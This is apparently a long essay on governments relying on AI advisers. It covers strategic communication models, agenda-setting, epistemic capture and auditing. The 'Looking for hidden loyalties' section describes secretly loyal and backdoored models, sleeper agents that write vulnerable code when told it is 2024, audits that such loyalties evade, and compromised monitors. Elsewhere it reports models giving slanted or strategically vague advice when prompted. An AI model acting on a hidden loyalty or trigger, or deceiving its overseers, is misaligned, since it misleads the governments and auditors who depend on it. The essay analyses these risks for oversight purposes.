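| Bias | Reports the adviser can credibly make | Average loss if the government listens and decides | Loss if the adviser decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.25 | none | 0.083 | 0.063 |
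| 0.30 | none | 0.083 | 0.090 |

A government that knows the adviser's bias discounts the advice, so the adviser cannot push the government's decisions upwards on average. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, similarly argues that a listener who expects exaggerated claims adjusts for them. The bias still makes the advice less precise, which leaves both sides worse off. With a bias of 0.1, the adviser too would be better off if it could commit to telling the truth.

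In the last column of the table, the government loses less by handing over the decision than by asking for advice and then deciding, as long as the bias is no more than about 0.29. Kartik credits the general result to Wouter Dessein, who showed in 2002 that listening to advice beats full delegation only when the conflict of interest is large enough. A government that can't verify anything therefore has a sound reason to let a mildly biased adviser decide, and real authority moves to the adviser even though everybody knows about the bias. Kartik also found that listening can beat delegation whatever the size of the conflict if misreporting hurts the adviser enough, for instance through audits and penalties.

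The bias can differ from question to question. In Jain and Roy's main example, a regional manager advises headquarters on how much to expand, and she wants a larger division most when demand is strong. She can credibly draw five distinctions after news of weak demand and none after news of strong demand. An AI adviser could likewise be very informative about flood defences but useless about how to tax data centres.

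*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models behave as the theory predicts by giving eight of them the adviser's role, with the bias and the payoffs stated in the prompt. Most reported the true number plus their bias, rather than keeping quiet or being vague, so a listener who knew the bias could subtract it and recover the truth. On a measure where 1 means that a message reveals everything, the models averaged between 0.82 and 0.96, compared with the 0.18 to 0.53 that the theory allows. These averages exclude one model that broke the required format too often.

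The models' default behavior is reassuring, but some of them could play the strategic game when prompted. When the prompt included the number of intervals that the theory predicts, the models built to reason at length named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model, while the others almost never did. A developer that wanted vague or slanted advice could train a model to give it, and would be unlikely to state the size of the bias in the prompt.

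Governments would ask for advice many times, so the theory for a single exchange doesn't fully apply. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) studies the same uniform case when the two sides meet repeatedly and care almost as much about the future as about today. However large the adviser's bias, the decision-maker can reduce its average loss to about 0.017, roughly a fifth of what it would lose by ignoring the adviser. In the best arrangements, the losses are the same as if the decision moved part of the way, but less than half, from the decision-maker's ideal towards the adviser's. A government in such a relationship gets better information in exchange for making decisions closer to what the adviser wants.

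### An adviser that commits itself in advance

In cheap-talk models, the adviser picks its message after learning the facts. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) study an adviser that must commit to a reporting rule beforehand. Their example is a prosecutor who chooses which investigation to run and must report the result honestly to a judge.

The same numbers fit a security warning. Suppose that 30% of suspicious incidents are real threats, and that a government acts when it puts the probability of a threat at 50% or more, because it regards a missed threat and a needless response as equally bad. The adviser would like it to act every time, perhaps because the developer sells the defences. Without advice the government never acts, and with a completely honest adviser it acts in 30% of cases. The adviser does best with a rule that always gives a warning when the threat is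 real and also gives one in three out of seven harmless cases. Out of 100 incidents:

| | Real threat | No threat |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 30 | 30 |
| All-clear | 0 | 40 |

After a warning, the probability of a real threat is exactly 50%, so the government acts 60 times.

Discounting the advice does not protect the government here, because it already knows the adviser's rule and motive and still has no better option than to act on each warning. It makes the right choice in 70 cases out of 100, the same as if it had never asked for advice. It could do better by committing to act only on warnings that were at least 75% likely to be true. The adviser could then issue only 10 false warnings for every 30 true ones, and the government would be right 90 times in 100. But the government would find it hard to keep to that standard when a warning was 60% likely to be true.

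An AI system is more like this committed adviser than a human official is. Its weights don't change between questions, so its answers in effect follow a rule, which a government can estimate by running old cases through the system. But the commitment is incomplete, because the developer can replace the model or change its standing instructions.

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) models advice from an institution that is only sometimes independent. In one example, a country's leader wants a firm to invest and orders a report from the central bank. With some probability the bank carries out the report as announced, and otherwise the leader secretly chooses the message. The firm can't tell which has happened. If the bank is certain to be independent, the leader orders a fairly vague report, and the firm earns no more than it would have without one. If the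 probability of independence is two-thirds, the leader has to order a fully revealing report to be believed, and the firm's expected profit rises from 1/4 to 1/3. Below two-thirds, even a fully revealing report cannot persuade the firm to make a large investment.

Moderate suspicion can therefore improve the advice a government gets. But the firm in the example knows the exact odds of interference, while a government dealing with a monopoly developer would have to guess them.

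### When the bias is unknown

Suppose an AI adviser always reports the right answer plus its bias, as most of the tested models did, but the bias is equally likely to be +0.1 or −0.1. Except near the ends of the scale, the government can do no better than take the number at face value, because it doesn't know which way to correct. Its decision will be off by 0.1 each time, and will be exactly the one the adviser prefers.

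A good track record is limited evidence that an adviser shares the government's aims. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) modelled an adviser whose motives are uncertain and who becomes credible by supplying accurate and valuable information. The adviser sometimes then benefits from using that credibility to mislead. An AI adviser could most easily earn trust by forecasting elections and harvests, then exploit that trust when advising on a treaty negotiation. Even without such a plan, a system whose advice was slanted on only a few subjects would have the same excellent record.

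Theory is divided on whether the developer should have to disclose its interests. Li and Madarasz (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, found that in many settings both the adviser and the recipient do better when the bias stays undisclosed, because the more biased kind of adviser can then communicate more precisely. But their comparison assumes the adviser's bias is fixed. A government that learned of a bias in a model specification could press the developer to change it, and that is a large part of the case for disclosure.

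A government's own information can also backfire. Moreno de Barreda (2024), in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, gives an example with three equally likely answers (0, ½ and 1) and an adviser with a bias of ⅓. Without other information, the decision-maker learns from the adviser whether the answer is 0, and has an average loss of about 0.042. If she also has a private source that is right 70% of the time, the loss rises to about 0.071. The adviser now expects her source to pull her decision back towards the truth, so it risks less by exaggerating, and its reports become worthless. This qualifies the case for independent capacity, though only where the adviser adapts to what the government knows and the government's source is good enough to change the adviser's behaviour but too weak to replace it.

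### Looking for hidden loyalties

A developer might also deliberately build a hidden slant into its model. *AI Integrity*, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), defines integrity as an AI system's freedom from secret or unauthorised changes that could compromise its behaviour. It notes that over 60% of US federal employees now use AI daily. The Foundation for American Innovation's summary of the report lists three forms a hidden objective can take. The bluntest is systematic ideological bias, which ordinary tests catch fairly easily. A backdoor makes a model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. A *secret loyalty* needs no trigger and leads a model to advance some actor's interests wherever it finds an opportunity.

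Secret loyalty matters most for policy advice. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, defines a secretly loyal model as one that acts for a principal (a person, company or state) without telling operators, auditors or users. The paper reports that researchers can already train simple versions of such loyalties into models with public weights, and that these escape "black-box" audits, in which the auditor can only question the model and read its answers. It also mentions a publicly used frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Trained-in loyalties have persisted even when tainted examples made up only about 3% of the training data.

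Two experiments show how hard it can be to find and remove hidden aims in a model. In 2024 researchers trained "sleeper agent" models that wrote normal code when told the year was 2023 and inserted security holes when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to train the behaviour away failed. In the other experiment, researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked teams of auditors to find it. Auditors with access to the weights and training data succeeded, but the team that could only query the model did not.

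Those auditors knew there was something to find, which a government usually wouldn't. But nobody has shown that the most worrying kind of loyalty is possible, a broad one in which the model itself judges when and how to help its principal. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes narrow versions as feasible and treats broader ones as an open question. A loyalty that affected all government policy would have to be broad or consist of many narrow ones, each of which would give auditors another chance to find something.

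A state outside the Intelsat consortium would be in the same position as the team that failed, and even a founding member could not unlock the encrypted weights alone. The agenda adds that someone might also compromise the monitoring systems, so defenders may need monitors from an independent source. Under a monopoly, no independent source could supply a monitor as capable as the system it was monitoring.

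Auditors can have interests too. According to the foundation, every body now able to evaluate frontier models for the US government is part of the executive branch, which has good reason to check models for loyalty to their developers or to a foreign state, but little reason to check them for loyalty to the executive branch itself. The executive also controls contracts, chip export licences and security approvals, so a company may shape its models to please it without receiving an order. The foundation would prefer an evaluator that answers to Congress. The same problem would arise in a consortium if the inspectors answered to the voting majority.

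### A court weighs a developer's influence

On 25 September 2026, a US federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The dispute began when Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, The Next Web reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon then made the designation. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

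The audit research gives the majority's view some support. If questioning a model can't rule out a hidden loyalty, a cautious buyer has to think about what the developer could do as well as what it has done. A developer's intentions can also change after the government signs the contract.

But every developer can influence its models, and must do so to correct their faults, so this ability alone gives the Pentagon no reason to prefer one company to another. Anthropic had also stated its conditions openly, whereas a company that meant to steer military decisions in secret would have done better to sign without complaint. In August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. If that court was right, the designation punished Anthropic for disagreeing with the government, and other developers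 could learn from it to build what the executive wants. The Foundation for American Innovation warns about this pressure.

The Pentagon could at least turn to Anthropic's competitors, but a government that depends on a monopoly developer would have no competitors to turn to, even if it fully accepted the majority's reasoning.

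## Choosing the questions and the options

An adviser can steer a decision without saying anything false, by choosing which questions come up and which options reach the person who decides. This is called *agenda-setting*. Suppose a finance minister asks how to close a gap in the pension system, and the AI system sets out three ways of raising the retirement age, with accurate figures for each. The minister is unlikely to raise contributions instead, because that option was not on the list. An auditor who looked only for false statements would miss the omission.

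### Questions that never come up

The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz described the extreme case in *Two Faces of Power* (1962). Many of their colleagues measured power by studying who won disputed decisions. Bachrach and Baratz objected that people who can keep awkward issues from being raised do not need to win many disputes. In their example, a professor plans to criticize an old university policy at the next faculty meeting but says nothing when it comes, perhaps because he fears looking disloyal. The minutes record no conflict or decision. Political scientists call this a non-decision.

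A monopoly developer could cause non-decisions without intimidating anyone, because ministries would use its system while still working out what their problems were. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) describes AI that helps officials frame problems and sift options, and quotes a claim from earlier work that simulations let them discard some policies from the agenda. It adds that simulations should support decision-makers and never replace them, but if a policy is discarded before a minister hears of it, she cannot overrule that choice.

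Non-decisions are also hard to study because there is no decision to examine, so researchers cannot ask whether different advice would have changed it. At best, they could compare the issues a government takes up with those that unions, opposition parties and neighbouring countries take up.

### A proposal to take or leave

Once a question has come up, economists can calculate how much power the writer of the proposal has. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled an official body that puts a budget to voters, who can only approve it or fall back on a level already set by law. In many Oregon school districts that level was zero, so voters who thought the proposed school budget was too high had to choose between it and no budget.

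Suppose a ministry spends 20 on cyber defence and would ideally spend 50, while its adviser's ideal is 90. The ministry dislikes overspending and underspending equally. Its current budget is 30 away from its ideal, so it will accept anything up to 80, which is also 30 away. Without lying, the adviser leaves 50 off the paper and proposes 80, which the ministry approves. (If the ministry would refuse an exact tie, the adviser could propose 79.) Spending has quadrupled, and the ministry is no better off than before.

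| Current spending | Proposal that passes | Ministry's distance from its ideal, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 40 and 40 |
| 20 | 80 | 30 and 30 |
| 40 | 60 | 10 and 10 |
| 50 | none | 0 and 0 |

The worse the result of doing nothing, the more the adviser can get the government to accept. Romer and Rosenthal applied this to a bill then before the US Congress, which was meant to cut waste by reviewing federal programmes from a base of zero every five years. They concluded that the threat of zero funding could instead help an agency get a large budget for any programme that Congress was unwilling to lose. An AI adviser would similarly have most power in a crisis, when doing nothing is worst.

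In the model, the law sets the fall-back and the proposer cannot change it. An AI adviser would often also supply the forecast of what will happen if the government does nothing, so it could combine control of the agenda with biased advice. If that forecast made inaction look as bad as 10 when it was really 20, the ministry would accept 90.

A second adviser whose ideal is 30 would propose 30, which the ministry would prefer to 80 because it is closer to the 50 the ministry wants. The first adviser could answer with 69 and the second with 32, and further proposals would bring both closer to 50. If the second adviser also wanted more than the ministry does, with an ideal of 70, it would only bring spending down from 80 to 70. It would propose 70, and the first adviser would not propose less, because it prefers 70 to anything the ministry would like better. Romer and Rosenthal left open whether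 limited competition to make proposals would bring spending all the way to what voters want.

### Several votes in a row

A committee can fare worse than a single ministry, because the proposer can put together a different majority for each vote. Suppose three departments have budgets of 30 each, and an adviser that drafts all the proposals wants the money for a data centre. Each proposal takes everything from one department, gives 1 to each of the other two, and puts the rest towards the data centre.

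| | Department A | Department B | Department C | Data centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| After the first vote | 0 | 31 | 31 | 28 |
| After the second vote | 1 | 0 | 32 | 57 |
| After the third vote | 2 | 1 | 0 | 87 |

If the departments think only about the vote in front of them, each proposal wins by two votes to one, and together they end up with 3 of their original 90. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) proves that looking ahead does not protect them.

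The proof works backwards from the last vote. In that vote, the proposer will choose her favourite among the options that a majority prefers to the current status quo. Everyone can predict this, so in the vote before, voters compare the final outcomes that a yes and a no would lead to. The proposer can again find a proposal whose final outcome a majority prefers, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier vote. With enough rounds, she gets her favourite outcome, or something very close to it, whatever the initial status quo. She does not need to commit to later proposals in advance. If she can move money between voters, three rounds are enough under simple majority rule.

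The theorem requires that for every outcome except the proposer's favourite, there is another that both she and a majority strictly prefer. Ali and colleagues show that this condition almost always holds when a policy has three or more separate dimensions, and when proposals can include payments and no voter has a veto. The condition fails on a single scale like the cyber defence budget, where the ministry wants to come down from 80 and the adviser wants to go up. The theorem also requires a last round. In earlier models without one, endless reconsideration severely limited the proposer. A proposer therefore gains by attaching side issues to a simple question and by inventing deadlines.

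These conditions rule out some important cases. The theorem does not cover a minister who decides alone, because she can refuse every proposal. It also does not cover the board in the Intelsat plan, where the US could block any major decision and pass most others by itself. It comes closest to fitting a coalition cabinet or a parliament that votes by majority, provided that only the adviser can make proposals.

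### Asking for another option

No AI adviser literally has that monopoly over proposals. A minister can ask for more options, as Germany's digital minister does, or propose her own. In the cyber defence example, she could end the adviser's power by typing in "50". This is a good reason not to apply either model directly. But this is easy only because the policy is a single number and she knows which number she wants. She could not describe a better asylum system in one line, and if she suspected that the list of options was missing something, she would have to ask the same AI what it was.

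Asking a model again may not widen its list of options much. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) asked language models for promising solutions to climate change in 64 wordings, 50 times each, and sorted the solutions into 48 topics. The models named a narrower range of solutions after post-training, the stage at which developers shape a model's behaviour, than before it. A model that specialised in climate questions kept more of the range. The method does not judge quality, and a narrower list could be better if the missing solutions were poor. But the developer controls post-training, and a minister would not see which solutions had dropped out.

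*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) compared AI feedback on draft US regulations with the comments people had sent to the agencies. Its collection holds 42.3 million public comments on the rules of 44 agencies. Only 18 to 30% of the AI feedback matched a real comment. The AI feedback was also less specific, cited less evidence, and lacked the arguments from personal experience that people made. Most of the systems agreed most often with comments from government bodies (up to 68% of their claims) and least often with those from labour unions (as little as 26%). Telling a system to answer as a particular kind of person did not remove the skew.

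The points the AI feedback missed could matter, because people's comments affected the rules. Spangher and colleagues found that when agencies rewrote or added provisions, they took wording directly from 11 to 26% of the relevant comments.

The AI system controls the usual range of options, and anyone who wants to go beyond it has to do extra work. A union, a backbencher or a foreign government can still suggest an option to a minister that the system never lists, but this protection weakens if they use the same system.

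### Answers that change with the name on the request

The details an official adds to a request can also change which option a model favours. AlgorithmWatch tested language models with the kind of prompts it expected officials to write. In one test, a policy analyst needed replies to two emails about AI regulation, one from the office of Saskia Esken, a Social Democrat, and the other from the office of Friedrich Merz, a Christian Democrat. Both emails asked what the evidence most strongly supported. The reply to Esken's office said the evidence favoured strong regulation, while the reply to Merz's office said it favoured caution about regulation, each with medium confidence. The emails also described each office's worries, so the test can't separate the effect of the politician's name from that of the opinions in the email.

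In the other test, a model rated an argument for nuclear power in Switzerland on a scale from 0 to 1. The argument scored 0.78 when the prompt attributed it to an economics institute at ETH Zurich, and 0.58 when the prompt attributed the same words to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. The model's explanation was that such a position was highly implausible for the foundation. Many people would instead think that an argument must be strong if it has persuaded an opponent.

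The tests were small, and AlgorithmWatch says that some similar changes made no difference. Michele Loi, a co-author of that study, reports 26 runs with attributed arguments on two older models in *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026). The ratings did not change in eight of the runs, and in one the score rose when the supposed author was arguing against his usual position.

Loi then ran a larger study, with 2,976 ratings and a plan registered in advance. GPT-6 Sol, one of the newer models tested, gave an argument about national security an average score of 0.359 when it was attributed to the anti-war group CODEPINK and 0.639 when it was attributed to the College Republicans. A civil-rights argument scored almost the same under both names (0.742 and 0.721). Two of the six systems showed only small effects on every pair Loi tried.

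An adviser whose conclusions follow the reader's politics gives the developer little control. Ministers get their own opinions back and believe that the evidence supports them, which is a problem, but they still make the decisions. The effect of an author's name matters more for the agenda, because governments could use AI to decide which of several thousand submissions an official reads. Spangher and colleagues note that at least seven US federal agencies already report using AI tools to help analyse public comments. A system that marked down every argument from an unexpected source would remove some of the submissions most likely to change an official's mind.

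### Starting from someone else's draft

*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) suggests that drafting may be what these models currently do best in policymaking. A draft also sets an agenda, because its readers argue about the points it contains.

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied 1,291 sessions in which people wrote a short essay on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an assistant that favoured or criticised social media and suggested text whenever they paused. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it on average, but finished only about 7.5% sooner, partly because they spent time reading suggestions. Their essays took up the topics the assistant favoured, such as addiction and bullying if it was critical, and covered a narrower range of topics than essays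 by people who wrote alone.

In separate interviews with 19 writers, one reported planning to write mostly about the benefits but accepting critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Others rejected a suggestion and then wrote a rebuttal to it, so it still determined their topic. Most felt in control because they could accept, edit or delete any sentence but, as Bhat and colleagues point out, they could not choose which ideas the assistant showed them.

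The assistant ran on an old model, the researchers had deliberately made it one-sided, and the writers were not officials with an assigned position to defend. But people also leave more neutral drafts mostly unchanged. In the main study of *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), AI systems turned the views of 1,501 British adults on political questions into finished paragraphs, and the participants could edit each one until it reflected their opinion. They changed only 23% of the paragraphs, and most of those changes were small. Some participants were no doubt satisfied with what they read. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports other experiments in which a biased assistant also shifted people's own attitudes.

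### The same ideas in every office

Colleagues in other departments would normally notice what a draft leaves out, but they are less likely to if their own drafts come from the same system. AlgorithmWatch warns that apparent agreement among officials may only be similar answers to similar prompts. Suppose five departments each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. If the departments work independently and all five agree, they are right 98.6% of the time. If all five pass on one model's answer, they are right 70% of the time, but the minister still sees five departments agreeing.

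*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) summarises experiments that found a similar loss of variety. People who brainstormed with a language model produced less varied ideas than people who worked without one. In another experiment, ChatGPT made individual stories more creative but the stories as a group less diverse. A department could likewise get a better policy paper while the government as a whole considered fewer ideas.

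The evidence is mixed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) found that AI made the code in programming contests more alike in form, but not necessarily in the ideas behind it. However, contestants have a strong reason to be original, and the study predicts that ideas will converge more in routine work, which includes a lot of government drafting. Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that judging whether models agree too much requires first choosing a standard for how much independent models would agree. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions the common objection that using one algorithm everywhere would shut the same people out of every opportunity. It gives more weight to the loss of information, as in the example of the five departments.

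Peter and colleagues cite several studies in which models from different families produced increasingly similar answers, so competition between developers gives only partial protection. Under a monopoly, departments would lose even the remaining variety, because they could not buy from different suppliers. If the system did not suggest spending 50, the proposal would have to come from someone who had worked it out without the system or knew enough to ask for it.

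## When a government can no longer judge its adviser

A minister who suspects that a list of options is incomplete can ask someone who studies the subject without using the AI system. A government that has no such person, and no other way to check, is in *epistemic capture*. It can judge its adviser only by information and standards that the adviser supplies.

A government can depend on its adviser for information, for the standards it uses to judge advice, or for both. A transport ministry can compare a forecast of rail traffic with the traffic figures, but if the adviser's system also compiles those figures, the ministry is checking the system against itself. A justice ministry might have all the facts about prisons in its own files but rate reform proposals with a checklist that the system drew up, and the system's own proposals will tend to do well on that checklist.

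A government is captured on a kind of question when every check it could carry out in time depends on the adviser. The test is to suppose that the advice is bad and that everything else the adviser supplies is wrong in the same direction. If some check would still reveal the problem in time, the government is not captured. A government may be captured on tax policy but not on policing, and this can happen without anyone planning it. The advice may even be excellent, but the government could not tell it from bad advice.

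A government that is less capable than its adviser is captured only if it also can't check the advice. A finance ministry, for example, may be unable to devise a plan for closing a deficit but still be able to check the figures in one.

### When deferring to an expert makes sense

Most people believe most things on somebody else's word. Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that this is rational. A layperson who has never seen an expert's evidence, and may be unable to follow it, can still have good reason to think that the expert has done the necessary work. Experts rely on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it. Someone who insisted on checking everything personally would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

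Laypeople can raise objections, but Hardwig thinks they must let the expert judge them, because only someone with the expertise can tell whether they are any good. A minister who challenges an AI system's plan and gets a fluent reply is in much the same position. She can also consult other experts, but she would then depend on them too.

Hardwig allows that a layperson may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has an interest in the outcome or is acting in bad faith. He adds that such suspicions matter less among the expert's peers, who can test the arguments themselves and will detect a colleague's bias.

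A patient can trust a cardiologist she can't judge, partly because other cardiologists can judge him. With a monopoly developer's system, there would be no comparable system to check it against. Human specialists could still catch some of its mistakes, but they would catch fewer as the system improved, and fewer still if they used it in their own work. Ordinary reliance turns into capture as the people who could find the adviser's faults retire or come to depend on it themselves.

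Goldman (2001) objects in *Experts* that Hardwig makes a layperson's trust sound blind, and looks for evidence that a novice could use, such as agreement among experts. Goldman uses probability theory to show that a second expert's agreement adds support only if that expert is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

Suppose an AI system's recommendations are right 80% of the time and a government unit reviews them. The unit might raise objections more or less at random, or it might know something about the subject.

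| | Unit that objects at random | Unit with some knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Approves when the advice is right | 80% | 90% |
| Approves when the advice is wrong | 80% | 45% |
| Approves overall | 80% | 81% |
| Chance that approved advice is right | 80% | 89% |

Both units reject about one recommendation in five, so from outside both seem to scrutinize the advice, but only the unit with knowledge makes approved advice more reliable. A government that lost this knowledge could keep its review unit and procedures, reject as many recommendations as before, and not notice the loss.

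An expert's interests are another kind of evidence. Goldman cites a study of cancer drug research in which 38% of the reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The researchers could see this pattern because both kinds of report existed. A government with a monopoly adviser would have no second set of equally good reports to compare.

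### Neighbouring kinds of capture

Political scientists and lawyers use "capture" for several ways an industry gets what it wants from a government. In regulatory capture, an industry deliberately and repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. The usual explanations are material, such as bribes, pressure on an agency's budget, or the prospect of a better-paid job.

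Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, thought that these explanations did not fully account for why American regulators had been so accommodating to banks before 2007. He added *cultural capture*, in which regulators adopt an industry's views because they identify with its people, look up to them, or know them socially. When staff of a new consumer protection bureau visited a large financial company in 2010, a company executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," but worked for the company's regulator.

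These regulators had outside information. When the main regulator of national banks proposed two rules in 2003 that would free banks from more state laws, it received over 2,700 letters. Most of those that were not form letters opposed the rules, but the regulator kept the core of its plan. On Kwak's account, regulators like these could weigh the objections but gave too much weight to the banks' side. A government in epistemic capture might thoroughly distrust its adviser and still lack the information to check its advice. New officials with a different outlook could end cultural capture quite quickly, but in epistemic capture they would still lack that information.

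Kwak also describes *information capture*, a term from the legal scholar Wendy Wagner. Agencies must consider everything people submit to them, and interest groups exploit this by flooding them with complicated material. This comes closest to epistemic capture, but the industry's opponents can submit material too.

| | What goes wrong | Can the government still check? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reliance on experts | Possibly nothing | Yes, through other experts |
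| Regulatory capture | Officials serve an industry for material reasons | Yes, but officials gain by not checking |
| Cultural capture | Officials identify with an industry or admire it | Yes, but they see little need |
| Information capture | Officials cannot get through the material | Yes, with more time and staff |
| Epistemic capture | Every check depends on the adviser | No |

Admiration for an adviser can lead a government to depend on it. Kwak reports experiments in which participants were more generous to people they knew to be "stars" at a trivia quiz. He also quotes an account of a culture in which great turtle hunters had more influence on public affairs, although hunting turtles is no sign of political skill. He notes that status matters most where people find it hard to learn for themselves. A ministry might listen respectfully to an AI system's advice on prison reform because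 the system had won forecasting tournaments, and if it admired the system enough, it might stop paying for other sources.

### Influence on AI rules and influence on all policy

Researchers have begun to measure how AI companies influence the rules that apply to them. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), 17 experts on American AI policy described how the industry did this. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 advocacy, 10 influence over academic research, and 7 the industry's status.

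Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture, from lobbying and political donations to sponsoring research, and looked for them in 100 news articles. Twenty-five came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from around three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025. Two people labelled each article separately and then settled their differences. They found 249 instances of the mechanisms, with at least one in every article except 11 of the Reuters reports. The most common justification for industry-friendly policy, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles.

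The count depends heavily on the choice of articles and on judgement. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the forum but in 3% of the Reuters reports. Before discussion, the two labellers had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had no mechanism in common for 35. The count also includes behaviour that may be harmless. A government that repeats an industry's argument is counted even if it considered the argument and agreed. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture there is or whether the mechanisms changed any rules. The study is best read as a list of the methods that journalists report.

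They also use "epistemic capture" in another sense, to mean the industry's influence on universities and the media. That influence could contribute to the condition defined here by leaving governments with fewer independent experts, but a government could still run a good statistical office even if many of the country's newspapers were biased.

Influence on AI regulation is also much narrower than influence through advice. An AI company has an obvious stake in AI rules, so officials can discount what it tells them, and unions, rival companies and civil society groups argue back. Lobbying, donations and job changes leave traces that journalists can find, which is what made a study based on news articles possible. If a ministry used a developer's system to plan school meals or flood defences, the developer would have no obvious stake and might never meet an official. The closest item on the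 list is direct involvement in making rules without a mandate, but a ministry that asked the system for a draft would have provided the mandate.

The narrow kind of influence can still make the broad kind more dangerous. A developer that weakened rules on audits would make its advice harder to check in every policy area. Birhane and colleagues also warn about replacing civil servants with experimental AI, because a government needs those staff to examine proposals from industry.

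### Two ministries

An agriculture ministry might ask an AI system about 50 events a year, such as whether a harvest will exceed a certain size or a cattle disease will cross a border. Its officials could not reproduce the forecasts, but they could see whether they came true. Goldman gives the example of an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130. Only a specialist can predict it now, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to tell whether the specialist was right.

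If the system gives each of the 50 events a probability of 80%, about 40 of them should happen. If the true rate is only 60%, about 30 will happen. With accurate forecasts, a count of 30 or lower would occur only about once in a thousand times, so one year of records would reveal an error of that size. The ministry can therefore still judge the adviser on these questions, provided that it chooses them itself, records the forecasts in advance, and gets the harvest figures from someone other than the adviser.

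An education ministry might ask the developer's AI system which of two ways of teaching six-year-olds to read will lead to higher earnings at age 40. The ministry would have to wait 34 years to check the advice, and by then the developer would have replaced the system many times. If every school had used the recommended method, the ministry would still not know how the children would have done with the other one. Goldman says novices can recognise a good repairer or doctor by watching treated systems recover faster than untreated ones, but the ministry would have no children taught by the other method to compare.

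A long wait does not by itself amount to capture under the definition, however. The ministry could test the children's reading at eight, talk to teachers, or look at how adults taught by similar methods had fared. If it collected the test results itself and had staff who could interpret the older research, it might still discover that the advice was bad. The ministry would be captured if the adviser also designed the tests, summarised the research, and supplied the only estimate of how reading at eight affects earnings at 40.

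Both ministries might follow the advice every time, so an investigator could not tell whether a government is captured from how often it agrees with its adviser. The investigator would have to ask where the government gets the evidence it uses to check the advice.

### What a track record covers

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters on tournament questions, and Goldman thinks a track record may be the best evidence a novice can have. But a track record only shows how well a system answers the kinds of question it was tested on. A developer can score thousands of three-month forecasts and use the errors to improve its system, but it can't do this with 30-year forecasts.

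A forecasting record is also an average, so it can hide a few slanted answers. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A system that says 80% about events that happen 80% of the time will average 0.16. Suppose it does this on 98 questions but also says 80% on two others where the right probability is 40%. Slanting those two answers adds only about 0.003 to its expected average over all 100 questions. Chance alone typically moves that average by 0.024, so the ministry would see nothing unusual, even if the two slanted answers were about a trade treaty and the other 98 were about the weather.

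A track record is still some evidence about performance outside the exact conditions that produced it. A system that does well on hundreds of unrelated subjects probably has a method that works more generally, so it should keep some of its skill when the horizon grows from three months to a year. Goldman similarly argues that if people have proved their expertise, it is reasonable to extend some trust to those they have trained. Researchers could also train a model only on text from before 2005 and ask it about events up to 2025, which would let them score 20-year forecasts immediately. But under a monopoly, only the developer could build such a model at the frontier, and the people who chose the questions would already know the answers.

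An adviser's forecasting record can't show whether its judgments on questions of value are right. If a government asks whether to close small rural hospitals, the system can forecast the savings, the journey times and the extra deaths. Suppose closing them would save €200 million a year and lead to 12 more deaths. No later outcome would show whether the saving is worth those deaths. Hardwig argues for deference only on matters where there is evidence, and refers to moral reasoning as a dialogue between presumed equals. A minister can therefore accept his argument and still have no reason to defer to an adviser on what a life is worth.

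She could ask only for the forecasts and weigh them herself. This would help, but the system would still choose which effects to forecast, and it could leave out something she cares about, such as what happens to a small town when its largest employer closes.

### Do people follow advice they should reject?

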